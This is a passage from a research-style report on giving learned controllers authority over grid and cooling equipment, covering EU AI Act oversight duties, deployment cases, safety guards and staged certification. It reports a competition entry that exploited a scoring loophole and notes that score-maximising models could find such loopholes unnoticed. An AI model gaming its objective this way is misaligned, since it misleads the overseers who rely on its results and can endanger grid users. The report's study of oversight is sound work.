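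A learned scheme that trips generators to prevent a collapse would probably qualify, but a demand forecast on an operator's screen probably would not. Closed-loop dispatch is harder to classify. Its failure could endanger people, which fits the definition, but the grid cannot run without dispatch, which counts against qualifying under the recital.

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article does not require a person to approve every action. A fast controller could therefore comply if trained staff can monitor it and switch it off, even if nobody could interrupt a particular trip. If the utility controls the system's automatic logs, it must also keep them for at least six months.

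These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them, as The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply to electricity supply from 2 December 2027, because the Act lists it among the high-risk uses in its third annex. For AI in regulated products such as machinery and lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028.

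The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk AI, but it excludes critical infrastructure, so a household that lost power because of a learned controller could not use this right to find out why. The revised EU directive on defective products may help some victims more. It applies to software sold from 9 December 2026, and lets a court presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. It covers injuries and damage to private property, but not a company's lost business.

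### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people cannot fairly be blamed for a learning machine's actions that they could neither predict nor control. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, makes the related argument that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability. Sean Burri, an engineer at Dominion Energy, wrote in Utility Dive that autonomous grids will need rules defining accountability for automated decisions.

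Matthias's argument is persuasive for individuals, because it would be unfair to blame a shift operator, or perhaps even a developer, for a mistake that neither could have foreseen. It is much weaker for a utility. The company chose to give the model automatic authority when it could have kept it advisory, and it knew that some of the model's actions would be unpredictable. Companies already answer for relays set by engineers who retired long ago.

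The deploying organisation is therefore already responsible for compliance, and for damages as far as the law allows them, but it may be unable to explain what went wrong and repair it. *AI deployment in electricity networks* (Yu, 2025), an independent review for the British government, lists clear governance for increasing autonomy as something still to be established. A utility need not wait for that governance. Before it gives a model any authority, it can refuse a contract that does not let it keep every version of the model and the inputs each version received.

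## Where do learned controllers already act without approval?

A few companies already let learned models control energy equipment. The best-documented cases are cooling systems in data centres and large buildings. Elsewhere it is often hard to tell whether a model controls anything, because suppliers and researchers call software "deployed" even when it only displays recommendations. Confirming that a model has control requires an operator's document or a technical paper showing that its output reaches the equipment without a person approving it.

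### Google's data centres

Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind began in 2016 with an advisory tool in which neural networks recommended settings for the cooling equipment and staff decided whether to apply them. Google reported that the tool cut cooling energy by up to 40%, a figure that Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls the industry's best-known benchmark. Critics objected that the claim lacked peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

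The pressure for automatic control came partly from the operators who were supposed to check the advice. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) report that operators had learned useful practices from the tool, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators wanted to know if they could get similar savings without doing it by hand.

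The version Google announced in August 2018 sends its settings straight to the plant. Every five minutes, the software collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature, and the software picks the combination predicted to use the least energy while staying within its safety limits. The data centre's own control system checks the settings against separate limits before applying them.

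Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, including these two layers of checks. The software discards actions it has low confidence in, watches continuously for violations and stays in constant contact with the plant. If it breaks a limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state, and a smooth handover keeps the equipment from changing suddenly. Operators can override the software or leave AI control at any time, and the plant then runs on its ordinary programmed rules.

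Google measured the result in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling, where a ton is about 3.5 kW of heat removed. Over nine months, the improvement grew from 12% to around 30%. The company deliberately kept the software within a narrow operating range, giving up some energy savings for safety. However, Google compared the plants with their own past performance, and the measure doesn't correct for the weather. One operator praised the software for exploiting cold winter conditions, which suggests the season affected the figures.

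Google seems to have kept the system. *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners of the corporate world?* (The Star, July 2022) reported that DeepMind's algorithms were still adjusting the data centres and that Google had begun to offer a similar service to its cloud customers. Gao had by then left to help found Phaidra, which sells AI control to industrial plants. Google does not seem to have published a long-run record of savings, failovers or operator exits, which would be much more useful to a utility than the early percentages.

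Other companies have followed. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14% to 21% that Zhan and colleagues (2025) reported from a learned controller in a working data centre. Uptime Institute warns that such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site would save.

### How a learned controller chooses a setting

The most detailed public account of this kind of controller comes from a later project by DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live tests on two chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning. One served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In reinforcement learning,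 software learns from the results of its own actions which ones score best, in this case by using the least energy.

Every five minutes, the software evaluates about 100,000 combinations of settings. Several separately trained neural networks predict the energy use and future sensor readings for each combination. Where their predictions differ, the software treats the result as uncertain. The next table shows the method with three invented combinations and a water temperature limit of 7.0°C.

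| Candidate | Predicted power | Predicted water temperature | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 ± 10 kW | 6.6 ± 0.2°C | 510 kW, 6.8°C |
| B | 470 ± 60 kW | 6.7 ± 0.2°C | 530 kW, 6.9°C |
| C | 450 ± 10 kW | 6.9 ± 0.3°C | 460 kW, 7.2°C |

The software adds the uncertainty to each prediction. It discards C, which would use the least power but might break the temperature limit. It then chooses A over B because B's saving is too uncertain.

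Sometimes the software instead favours uncertain candidates, to learn from them. It subtracts the uncertainty from the predicted power, which gives 490 kW for A and 410 kW for B, so it would most likely try B. It still excludes C.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies control of the two chiller plants as reinforcement learning but does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed case, because the public sources may describe predictive control instead. Luo and colleagues call the two core algorithms similar. The label makes little difference to how much authority the software has. A learned load forecast is only one input to security-constrained economic dispatch (SCED), but the networks in the cooling systems predict each action's effect, so their errors directly affect which action the software picks.

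### What three months of testing found

Luo and colleagues call the model's outputs recommendations, but the building's control system, rather than a person, accepts them. That system runs its own safety checks, may change an action before passing it on, and takes back control if the model has no safe action available.

To measure the savings, the team let the learned controller and Trane's programmed controller run each plant on alternate days for three months. It discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use complex. This test is far better evidence than Google's before-and-after comparison. Trane had tuned its programmed controller before the tests, so savings relative to an average plant might be larger.

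Savings were smallest in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment ran close to full capacity and the software could adjust little. The learned controller kept its predicted readings within limits about as often as the programmed one, but neither always did.

Utilities may learn more from the team's difficulties than from its savings. Trane's controller had followed fixed rules, so many settings never changed in the historical data. Models trained on those data often made predictions that didn't depend on the settings at all. The predictions looked accurate but were useless for choosing an action. The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time and checking whether predicted energy use changed as engineers expected. Records from a grid control room could easily have the same flaw, since operators tend to repeat actions they know to be safe.

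The building managers also had trouble writing down their own limits. The final list had 59 constraints on actions and 24 on sensor readings, and sometimes no action satisfied all the constraints on actions.

The learned controller was in control at each plant for roughly 45 days and made about 13,000 decisions there. Those decisions were far from independent, and the team retrained the model every day, but this is still more live operation than would be possible for any emergency scheme on a grid.

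### Other buildings, and trials that disappoint

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists more cases and describes the applications so far as low-risk and small-scale. The Canadian telecommunications company TELUS cut annual electricity use by nearly 12% in pilots at small data centres. In a 15,000-square-metre building in northern Europe, learned controllers took over heating and cooling in 2020, and spending on them reportedly fell by 54%. The saving is surprisingly large for a building that already used little energy, and the review does not explain how it was measured.

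Published accounts probably make learned controllers look better than they are, because companies have little reason to write about the ones they switched off. Zech, Hammes and colleagues (2026) are more candid in *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation*. They tried reinforcement learning in a university building with irregular occupancy and too few sensors. Early versions looked promising in simulation, but the gap between simulation and the real building was larger than expected.

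They also warn that a few uncomfortable days can destroy operators' trust, and that operators often disable systems they distrust. They consider it impossible to test two controllers side by side, since neighbouring rooms would receive conflicting treatment. Luo and colleagues avoided that problem by alternating controllers from day to day, but this works only if one day's decisions have little effect on the next day's results.

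### Power plants and batteries

Four Chinese coal plants use DeepThermal, an advisory tool that is often listed as a success for learned control. It reads more than 800 sensors and recommends values for about 100 settings, such as the valves that feed air to the burner. A control-room screen shows the current and recommended values, with colours to mark large differences, and the operator makes the change (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, *DeepThermal*, 2021).

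Its measured benefit is also modest. At one plant, combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.31 to 0.52 percentage points in about an hour. Half a point would save a 600 MW unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. But the tests lasted at most an hour and a half and had no comparison unit, so they can't show that the gain lasts.

A gas-turbine tuner is a more likely example. Siemens Energy and Dubai's electricity and water utility, DEWA, developed it in 2019 and installed it on four turbines. It uses reinforcement learning and a digital twin to adjust the turbine inlet temperature and reduce emissions. The safe-learning review calls it an "intelligent controller", which suggests it acts by itself, but does not describe who approves its settings or what happens when it fails.

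Battery trading software may bid all day without anyone approving each bid, though machine learning may only inform the bids rather than choose them. Tesla markets its Autobidder software as trading battery power autonomously, and says it combines statistics, machine learning and numerical optimisation. If the learned part only predicts prices, an ordinary optimiser chooses the bids. The system operator's dispatch program still determines how much of each bid to accept, so the software does not command the grid directly.

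Suppose a battery's trading software buys 100 MWh at $50/MWh because it forecasts an evening price of $150/MWh, but the price turns out to be $40/MWh. Ignoring energy lost in the battery, the owner loses $1,000 and the grid is unharmed. The risk to the grid would be greater if many batteries used the same forecast and were all empty when the system operator needed them. So although battery trading is a fair precedent for letting software risk its owner's money, it is a poor one for letting software decide whether the network is secure.

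### Claims of autonomous grids in China

The most ambitious claims about the grid itself come from China. In November 2019, Jiangsu Electric Power installed a learned voltage controller in its control centre. Every five minutes, the controller reads a snapshot from the energy management system (EMS) and calculates voltage settings for 12 generators around the city of Zhangjiagang, according to *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020).

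The published results come from simulations on those snapshots. Across 7,249 snapshots over six weeks, the controller found valid settings 99.41% of the time, failing in about 43 cases. It completely fixed 1,014 of the 1,019 snapshots with voltage violations and reduced line losses by an average of 3.6%. However, the team duplicated and shuffled the snapshots before dividing them into training and test sets, so most test cases had probably also appeared in training. The results are so far only weak evidence of how the controller performs in conditions that were not in its training data.

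Diao and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a closed-loop pilot was under way, in which the model would switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone. No outcome seems to be public. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes a similar system in a provincial control centre, still as a prototype. A conventional power-flow program checks each suggested action before it is carried out. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, some of them engineers from the system operator ISO New England, call practical deployment "nascent" in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024).

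Learned voltage control would enter an area that is already partly automated. France, Italy and China have automatic voltage control in three layers. Regulators on individual generators respond within seconds, zone controllers within minutes, and a slower optimisation sets the targets every 15 minutes or more. If a learned model only proposed targets to the slowest layer, the faster layers could stay in place as a fallback.

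The strongest recent claim concerns Xinchang County in Zhejiang province. According to Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026), when solar output surged on 12 June 2026, a dispatch agent trained by reinforcement learning ordered hydropower units to stop. It also automatically reconfigured two 35 kV lines and three 10 kV lines, which eliminated a reverse flow of power.

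If no dispatcher approved those commands, this is closed-loop machine learning on a public grid. The news report does not say whether anyone did, and it gives no limits, fallback or error rate. It reports a 32% rise in the pilot area's local use of renewable energy over the previous year, but new solar panels or sunnier weather could account for much of that. The lines are also part of the local distribution grid and operate at a small fraction of the voltage of the transmission lines in earlier examples.

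The distribution networks that some utilities call "self-healing" need not involve learning. Their automatic switches typically follow programmed rules to isolate a damaged section and reconnect customers on either side of it.

### Why cooling is an easier place to start

| | Cooling plant | Transmission network |
|---|---|---|
| Likely cost of an error | Wasted energy, discomfort, worn equipment | Overloads or voltage problems that can spread across a region |
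| Time to recover | Often minutes or hours, because buildings warm up slowly | Sometimes seconds; the final Iberian cascade took less than a minute |
| Room to experiment | Alternate days, one site at a time, with some deliberate exploration | Mostly simulation, shadow mode and small tests in safe conditions |
| Who bears the consequences | The owner, the occupants or the data centre's users | Neighbouring utilities, power plants and up to millions of customers |

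The contrast is weaker for some decisions than for others. A data centre can overheat much faster than an office, and Google still found automatic control acceptable because the local system enforced its own limits and could run the plant without the model. Adjusting a voltage target slightly every five minutes is more like controlling that cooling plant than like tripping a power station in 58 milliseconds. The cooling record would not support letting a learned controller trip generators, because the controller would have to be right the first time and nobody could reverse the trip before it took effect.

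Exploration is also harder to justify on a grid. A building manager may accept an hour of slightly inefficient operation so that the software can learn from it, but a transmission operator who let a model try the action with the most uncertain effects would be risking other companies' equipment.

Google could also make the decision alone. It owned the cooling plant, kept the savings and would have borne most of the harm from a mistake. The effects of a utility's mistake can spread to neighbouring networks within seconds, as they did in the south-western United States in 2011, so the neighbours have good reason to want a say before the utility lets a learned model act without approval.

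## Could a learned model meet the criteria earlier automation met?

Neighbours who want a say before a utility gives a learned model control will need criteria for judging the model. The histories of the older controls suggest nine, although nobody applied them as a list at the time. The table includes the wide-area damping controller even though it does not seem to have got beyond trials.

| Criterion | Automatic generation control (AGC) | Security-constrained economic dispatch (SCED) | Remedial action scheme (RAS) | Damping controller |
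|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for speed or scale | Yes, 900 signals an hour | Scale, but people have time to approve | Yes, 58 milliseconds at Jim Bridger | Yes, nobody can damp a swing by hand |
| Narrow task | Yes, bring one number to zero | Less so, it sets the output of most plants | Yes, respond to listed events | Yes |
| Limited action | Yes, the range of the units on control | Weakly, as the 2016 failure in California showed | Yes, a few units | Yes, 125 MW |
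| Testable specification | Yes, a short formula | Yes, an optimisation that staff can rerun | Yes, cases with known answers | Yes, a short formula |
| Known failure states | Partly, plausible false readings get through | Partly | Mostly | Mostly |
| Fallback | Governors | Emergency base points, manual dispatch | People reduce the plant's output | Switch off |
| Independent review | Voluntary committees at first | Regulators approve the market rules | Reliability coordinator | Still to come when the trials ended |
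| Operating evidence | Decades of constant use | Decades of constant use | Long use, but no public error rate | Six comparisons and four weeks unattended |
| Named owner | Balancing authority | System operator | Owner of the scheme | BPA, for the trial |

No control fully meets every criterion. A remedial action scheme (RAS) acts too rarely to build much of a record, so its owner relies on a narrow task, a list of tested cases and an outside review. Security-constrained economic dispatch (SCED) has a much broader task, but it builds a record by running every five minutes, and there is usually time to correct its mistakes. A learned model might also make up for weakness on one criterion with strength on others.

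All four controls have a rule that an engineer can read and test, which is the hardest criterion for a learned model to meet. Its developers can still specify the result it must achieve, such as how quickly voltage must recover. Research on emergency control shows how well this can substitute for a readable rule.

### How HADREC learned to shed load

From 2019 to 2022, PNNL led a project called HADREC with Google, PacifiCorp and the software company V&R Energy. It used reinforcement learning on simulated grids. One task was to disconnect customers when voltage stays low for several seconds after a fault, typically because air-conditioner motors have stalled. Utilities normally do this with relays that have fixed voltage thresholds, which can disconnect more customers than necessary.

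*Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hossain, Yin and colleagues, 2022) describes one learned controller in full. Every 0.1 seconds, the controller receives 180 numbers: the voltage at 142 places, the share of load still connected at 34 places, and four facts about the fault. It then chooses how much load to disconnect at each of the 34 places, from nothing to 20%.

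The developers took their target from a standard for voltage recovery. Voltage must return to 80% of normal within 0.33 seconds after the fault clears, 90% within 0.5 seconds and 95% within 1.5 seconds. At each step, the controller's score, or reward, is:

r = c₁ΣΔV − c₂ΣΔP − c₃u

- ΔV is the voltage shortfall at each monitored place, as a negative number, or zero if there is none.
- ΔP is the load disconnected at each place.
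- u is a penalty for trying to disconnect load where none is left.
- c₁, c₂ and c₃ are weights that the developers choose.

Suppose the weights set a penalty of 1 for each percentage point of voltage shortfall and 2 for each 10 MW of disconnected load. One second after the fault clears, a place at 86% is four points short, which adds a penalty of 4 at every step. Disconnecting 10 MW there is worthwhile if it restores the voltage. The weights therefore determine how many customers may lose power for a faster recovery, and an outside reviewer would have to approve that choice as well as the software. A much larger penalty applies if voltage is still below 95% after four seconds.

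To train the controller, a program generates 60 random changes to the neural network's internal numbers and simulates the effect of each change in both directions. It then adjusts the numbers using a combination of the 30 most successful changes and repeats the process.

Detailed simulation is slow, so Hossain and colleagues trained a second neural network to imitate the simulator. This cut training time from about 6,500 seconds to 800, and the resulting controller scored almost as well as one trained on the simulator itself. But they had to soften the penalty near the 95% limit because small errors in the imitation were disrupting training. They tested the controller on a standard power network with 300 connection points, with faults at 33 locations, 27 of which were not used in training.

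### Results on larger grids

*Convergence of AI, Physics, Computing, and Control for Intelligent Power System Control* (Huang, 2023) reports a much larger test on a synthetic Texas grid. The team trained a controller on 14,000 simulated scenarios in about two days and tested it on 56,000 others. The controller scored better than conventional load shedding in 99.7% of them and disconnected 26% less load on average.

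It did no better in the remaining 170 or so scenarios. Huang does not report the size of its worst failure, which matters more than the average saving for a last line of defence.

The evidence on speed is strong. On the 300-point network, the learned controller computed a response in 0.7 seconds, while a conventional method that optimises over predicted future conditions took 63.3 seconds. A later version could adapt to new grid conditions in about five minutes by adjusting a small set of numbers that describe the situation. This adaptation is useful, but the controller in service may then differ from the one that passed the tests.

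HADREC's limit on each action does not cap the total load it can disconnect, so a utility would need a separate limit on the total. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (2021) describes a related controller from the same research that can remove up to 20% of the load originally connected at a location in each step. At one step every 0.1 seconds, five steps could disconnect all the load there in half a second.

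The project also tested generator tripping on a model of PacifiCorp's system. In one case, the learned controller tripped one generator producing 300 MW, whereas conventional out-of-step relays tripped eight producing a total of 1,000 MW. Those relays act only once generators are losing step with the grid. A RAS like the one at Jim Bridger acts earlier and would have been a stronger baseline.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023) reports that the final version could switch between learned and rule-based control as a fallback. The team tested it on a model of a real grid with 20,000 connection points. The report describes the aim as giving fast control actions "to system operators", which suggests an advisory tool, although nobody could approve an action every 0.1 seconds. It lists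 no follow-on funding.

More recent work has not shown that a learned model can meet these criteria. *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026) gives each generator its own learned controller and reports that the controllers stabilised a simulated grid in all 24 trials. The grid has only 39 connection points, and 24 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 12%. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) still calls practical deployment challenging, partly because controllers must work in rare but critical events.

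### Learning to run a power network

Since 2019, a series of public competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network has tested software on slower decisions. Entrants write programs to keep a simulated grid running by rearranging connections within substations, switching lines and, in later editions, adjusting generators.

Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, adapted AlphaZero, the method that learned to play chess and Go by searching ahead through possible moves. Their best version kept a small grid with 14 substations running for 98.4% of the 28-day test period on average, compared with 10.5% for a controller that did nothing. They still conclude that a reliable controller needs rules based on engineers' knowledge of grids as well as reinforcement learning.

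The 2026 competition provides less support for learned control. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that uses conventional optimisation to propose actions and simulates each one ten minutes ahead before choosing. It completed 189 of 208 week-long tests on a grid with 118 connection points. Decisions were due every five minutes, and it made 99% of them in under 0.77 seconds.

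The team had also tried learned components. A model that proposed extra actions brought no detectable improvement, a model that ranked actions only matched the hand-written ranking, and a model that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. Krame Kadurha and colleagues limit this finding to the models they tried. It at least shows that a learned controller should have to outperform both a good conventional controller and taking no action.

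One of the entry's tactics would be useless on a real grid. The competition simulates attacks that disconnect lines, but it cancels an attack in a region where a vulnerable line is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one such line disconnected in each region. In the team's own tests, this reduced attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed runs from 679 to 706 out of 764. On a real grid, a storm could still bring down other lines, and disconnecting one in advance would remove spare capacity just when the grid might need it.

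Krame Kadurha and colleagues knowingly exploited the rule and explained it. A model trained to maximise its score could find a similar loophole without anyone noticing, so reviewers would have to examine the test as carefully as the result.

### Learned shortcuts for optimal power flow

The other main line of research aims to imitate optimal power flow, a calculation that already has a right answer. It finds the cheapest generator outputs that stay within the grid's limits. The full version, AC optimal power flow, includes voltages and reactive power and is hard to solve. System operators often use a simpler linear version, called DC, that leaves these out. Researchers train a neural network to predict the generator outputs directly from the loads. Each prediction takes milliseconds.

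High average accuracy does not make a prediction usable. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on common test grids. On a grid with 300 connection points, simple linear regression's predictions came within 0.003% of the lowest cost but broke network limits. On a grid with 118 points, the top-ranked method for the AC problem had an average error of 0.306% in ordinary conditions and 87% under heavy load. The AC results may overstate performance because they leave out cases in which the subsequent power-flow calculation found no solution.

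More training data made predictions more accurate but did not reliably reduce limit violations. Under heavy load, results stayed within limits mostly because of an added correction step.

The two-unit dispatch example shows how such a correction can work. With the line limit, the cheapest way to serve the 500 MW load is 200 MW from unit 1 and 300 MW from unit 2, at $13,200 an hour. Suppose a neural network predicts 190 MW and 300 MW, which leaves the grid 10 MW short. Unit 1 can rise by 10 MW before it reaches the line limit, and unit 2 can rise by 90 MW to its maximum of 390 MW. A repair step gives each unit the same fraction of its remaining room:

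10 ÷ (10 + 90) = 10%

Unit 1 rises by 1 MW and unit 2 by 9 MW. The new dispatch of 191 and 309 MW meets the load and costs $13,229, which is 0.2% above the lowest possible cost. *Optimization Learning* (2025) describes a network with built-in repairs for power balance and reserves that are guaranteed to find a workable dispatch if one exists. Line limits are harder to satisfy on a real grid, where many plants affect each line.

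Repairs that use a conventional solver reduce the speed gain. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, networks that predict voltages directly are 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than the usual solver, but supply and demand do not quite match. Networks that predict generator outputs, with a power-flow program computing the rest, are 40 to 140 times faster and meet the load exactly. Chen, Knueven and Jones (2026), in *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF*, start from the simpler DC solution and use a network to correct it. They report a 40-fold speedup, a cost within 1% of the optimum and very small average violations.

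Unfamiliar network layouts remain a problem for learned models. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality* describes a model that stayed more accurate than DC solvers when up to 20 lines or transformers were out of service, but calls performance on an entirely new grid an open challenge.

### Let a solver check the proposal

A repaired dispatch can still be far too expensive. In *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025) note that the cost error of learned dispatch can exceed 100% in the worst case even when it averages below 1%. They have the software prove each time that its result is good enough.

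One neural network predicts a dispatch, and a second predicts a set of prices. The software uses those prices to calculate a floor on the cost of any valid dispatch. Suppose the floor in the two-unit example is $13,150. The proposed dispatch costs $13,229, so it is at most 0.6% above the optimum, and the software accepts it under a 1% limit. If the second network had predicted worse prices and the floor were $12,900, the software could establish only that the dispatch was at most 2.6% above the optimum. It would then discard the proposal and run a conventional solver, even though the dispatch was within the limit. Poor price predictions can therefore cause unnecessary solver runs, but they cannot make the software accept a dispatch that exceeds the limit.

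On a model of the European grid with 9,241 connection points, this arrangement was up to 925 times faster than a conventional solver with a 1% limit, and more than 1,000 times faster with a 2% limit.

These speedups apply to large batches of problems. A system operator needs only one dispatch every five minutes, and conventional software already delivers it. The learned model is more useful for studying thousands of possible futures, where its results would inform people or set reserves. Its certificate also covers only the problem the model was given, so if the load forecast or a line limit were wrong, the certified solution would be for a problem that doesn't match the actual grid.

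### Let the model adjust a fixed control

A learned model can also supply one setting to a control that engineers already trust. For example, it could estimate the frequency bias in AGC from the season and which generators are running. Under the assumptions of Simpson-Porco's proof, the grid would stay stable even if the estimate was bad, as long as it was positive. A model could also choose the damping controller's gain within the recommended range of 9 to 12. The risk is small in both cases, though the benefit may be too.

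Using a learned model to arm a RAS could offer a larger benefit. In the earlier Jim Bridger example, the scheme had to shed 500 MW when the flow was 2,200 MW and the arming level was 1,700 MW. A model that recognised favourable conditions might raise the arming level to 1,800 MW, which would reduce the amount to be shed to 400 MW. The relays, the voting and the list of permitted trips would stay the same.

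The dangerous mistake is setting the arming level too high. If the level were 2,200 MW or more, the scheme would trip nothing when it should have tripped a unit. Engineers could prevent that by letting the model move the level no more than 100 MW from the value in their studies. But in this example, the scheme would then trip the same 530 MW coal unit whether it needed to trip 400 or 500 MW. Small adjustments help only if the scheme has smaller blocks to trip, such as wind farms.

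Replacing the stored coefficients with a learned model would probably count as a functional change under PRC-012-2, so the owner would need a new review. The reviewers and procedure for this already exist, which is an advantage.

### One action passes through a guard

A controller that chooses actions directly needs a runtime guard. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests one in simulation. The learned model proposes an action, and the guard simulates the next step and rejects the action if any line would exceed its limit. The guard then looks for a permitted action as close as possible to the rejected one.

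Suppose a learned controller switches shunt reactors. The 400 kV grid is at 396 kV, and the controller proposes disconnecting a reactor to raise it. A thorough guard might work as follows:

1. It checks that the controller may operate this reactor and has not switched it in the last ten minutes.
2. It checks that the measurements are recent and that the state estimator has a valid solution.
3. It calculates the voltage without the reactor, which is 403 kV and below the guard's limit of 415 kV.
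4. It repeats the calculation for the loss of each nearby line and generator. The highest result is 411 kV.
5. It sends the command, logs the result and compares the new voltage with the prediction.

If the controller proposed disconnecting a second reactor, the worst-case voltage might be 418 kV. The guard would reject the proposal, leave the reactor connected and hand control to a conventional voltage rule.

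The first action passed every check but could still be wrong. The voltage at a relay inside a solar plant may be higher than the voltage on the transmission grid, as happened near Granada in April 2025. If the guard's model doesn't include that relay, the guard cannot predict that the plant will trip. A wrong network model would also make the guard's predictions wrong.

The guard also can't catch the controller failing to propose a needed action, and it can't easily catch a series of small steps that each look safe but together use up the grid's reserves. In Malik's results, for example, when random actions passed through the guard, the simulated grid lasted an average of 102 out of 200 steps, even though the guard was designed to reject any action that would cause an overload at the next step.

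### Does a strict guard remove the benefit?

Sceptics can object that a guard strict enough to make a learned controller safe also makes it pointless. If a conventional program has to check every action, the check may take as long as finding the action by conventional methods. If the guard allows only cautious actions, the grid will run much as it did before.

Klamkin and colleagues answer the objection about speed well, because checking an answer can be far quicker than finding one. Malik's results partly answer the objection about caution. With the same kind of guard, the learned controller lasted 188 steps, compared with 102 for random actions, so the model still made a large difference with the guard in place. Without a guard, the learned controller lasted 164 steps. These are averages of 30 runs on a small grid, and random actions are a weak baseline.

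The competition results are less encouraging for learned control. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' entry included a published optimiser that completed only 70 of 764 runs when it acted alone. The full controller, which simulates each proposal before acting on it, completed 706 runs with the optimiser and 631 without it. This guard made an unreliable source of proposals useful, but that source was a conventional program. Learned proposals added nothing measurable, so there was little benefit from learning for the guard to remove.

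The objection is strongest for emergencies. A controller that acts every 0.1 seconds leaves little time to simulate the consequences of each action, so its guard may have to rely on simple caps. Those caps would limit the damage from a mistake but wouldn't show whether the action was right. Preparing the response in advance, as a RAS does, gives the guard much more time to run simulations.

### Four kinds of model

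The same criteria give quite different results for forecasts, learned optimisers, reinforcement-learning controllers and language-model agents. The table omits the criterion of a named owner because the utility or system operator can be the owner in every case.

| Criterion | Forecast | Learned optimiser | Reinforcement-learning controller | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for speed or scale | Yes, many forecasts every hour | Yes for large batches, little for one dispatch | Strong in emergencies | Weak for control |
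| Narrow task | Yes | Yes | If engineers restrict it | Only if other software restricts it |
| Limited action | Acts only through dispatch | Yes, after repair | Needs outside caps | Needs a list of permitted tools |
| Testable specification | Yes, compare with the actual load | Yes, compare with a solver | Results only | Mostly for the surrounding software |
| Known failure states | Partly | Yes, with a certificate | Few | Few |
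| Fallback | A simpler forecast | A conventional solver | Existing relays and rules | The operator |
| Independent review | Little | Little specific to learning | RAS review, if it applies | Little |
| Operating evidence | Extensive | Mostly simulation | Simulation and some buildings | Document work, not grid control |

Forecasts come closest to meeting the criteria. Staff find out within minutes or days how wrong each one was, and SCED already uses forecasts without separate approval. Their weakness is that nothing limits how far one bad forecast can shift the dispatch. A guard could compare each forecast with a simpler one and use the simpler one if they differ by more than, say, 500 MW.

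Learned optimisers with a certificate meet most of the technical criteria, but utilities have less need for them in real time. Utilities have more need for reinforcement-learning controllers, but the criteria are harder to meet because that need is greatest in emergencies, when evidence is scarcest and a guard has the least time to act.

Language-model agents have the weakest case for automatic authority because they are slower than other models and their task is hard to define narrowly. Mylonas and colleagues ran their Greek assistant with four different language models, and the software layer enforced its rules in all 1,416 runs while adding only 12 to 16 milliseconds per request. This is good evidence that the layer enforces its rules reliably, but choosing the right action still depended on the language model. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic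 AI for Critical Systems*, warn that an agent's errors can accumulate from one step to the next.

### From shadow mode to limited authority

Al-Refai and colleagues propose graded certification for such agents, as in aviation. They also recommend defining the conditions in which a system may operate and switching to a fallback outside those conditions. Grid engineers have already used a similar approach. WECC, for instance, first approved BPA's voltage-stability scheme as a safety net and later approved it for wider protection.

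The next table applies the idea to the reactor controller. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Stage | What the controller may do | Evidence for promotion | Conditions for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Nothing; staff record its proposals | A full year of records, with every rejected proposal explained | Missing records or repeated unexplained proposals |
| Advice | Show a proposal with a solver's results | Measured voltages match predictions, and operators catch deliberately planted errors | Operators approve planted errors |
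| Act unless vetoed | Switch one reactor after a two-minute wait | Few vetoes, each with a known cause | A harmful action, or a rise in vetoes |
| Act within limits | Switch up to two reactors an hour in approved conditions | Outside review and good results on stressed days | Unfamiliar conditions, a guard failure or a new model version |
| Support higher power flows | Planners count on it when they set line limits | Duplicate equipment and a tested procedure for losing it | Any loss of that protection |

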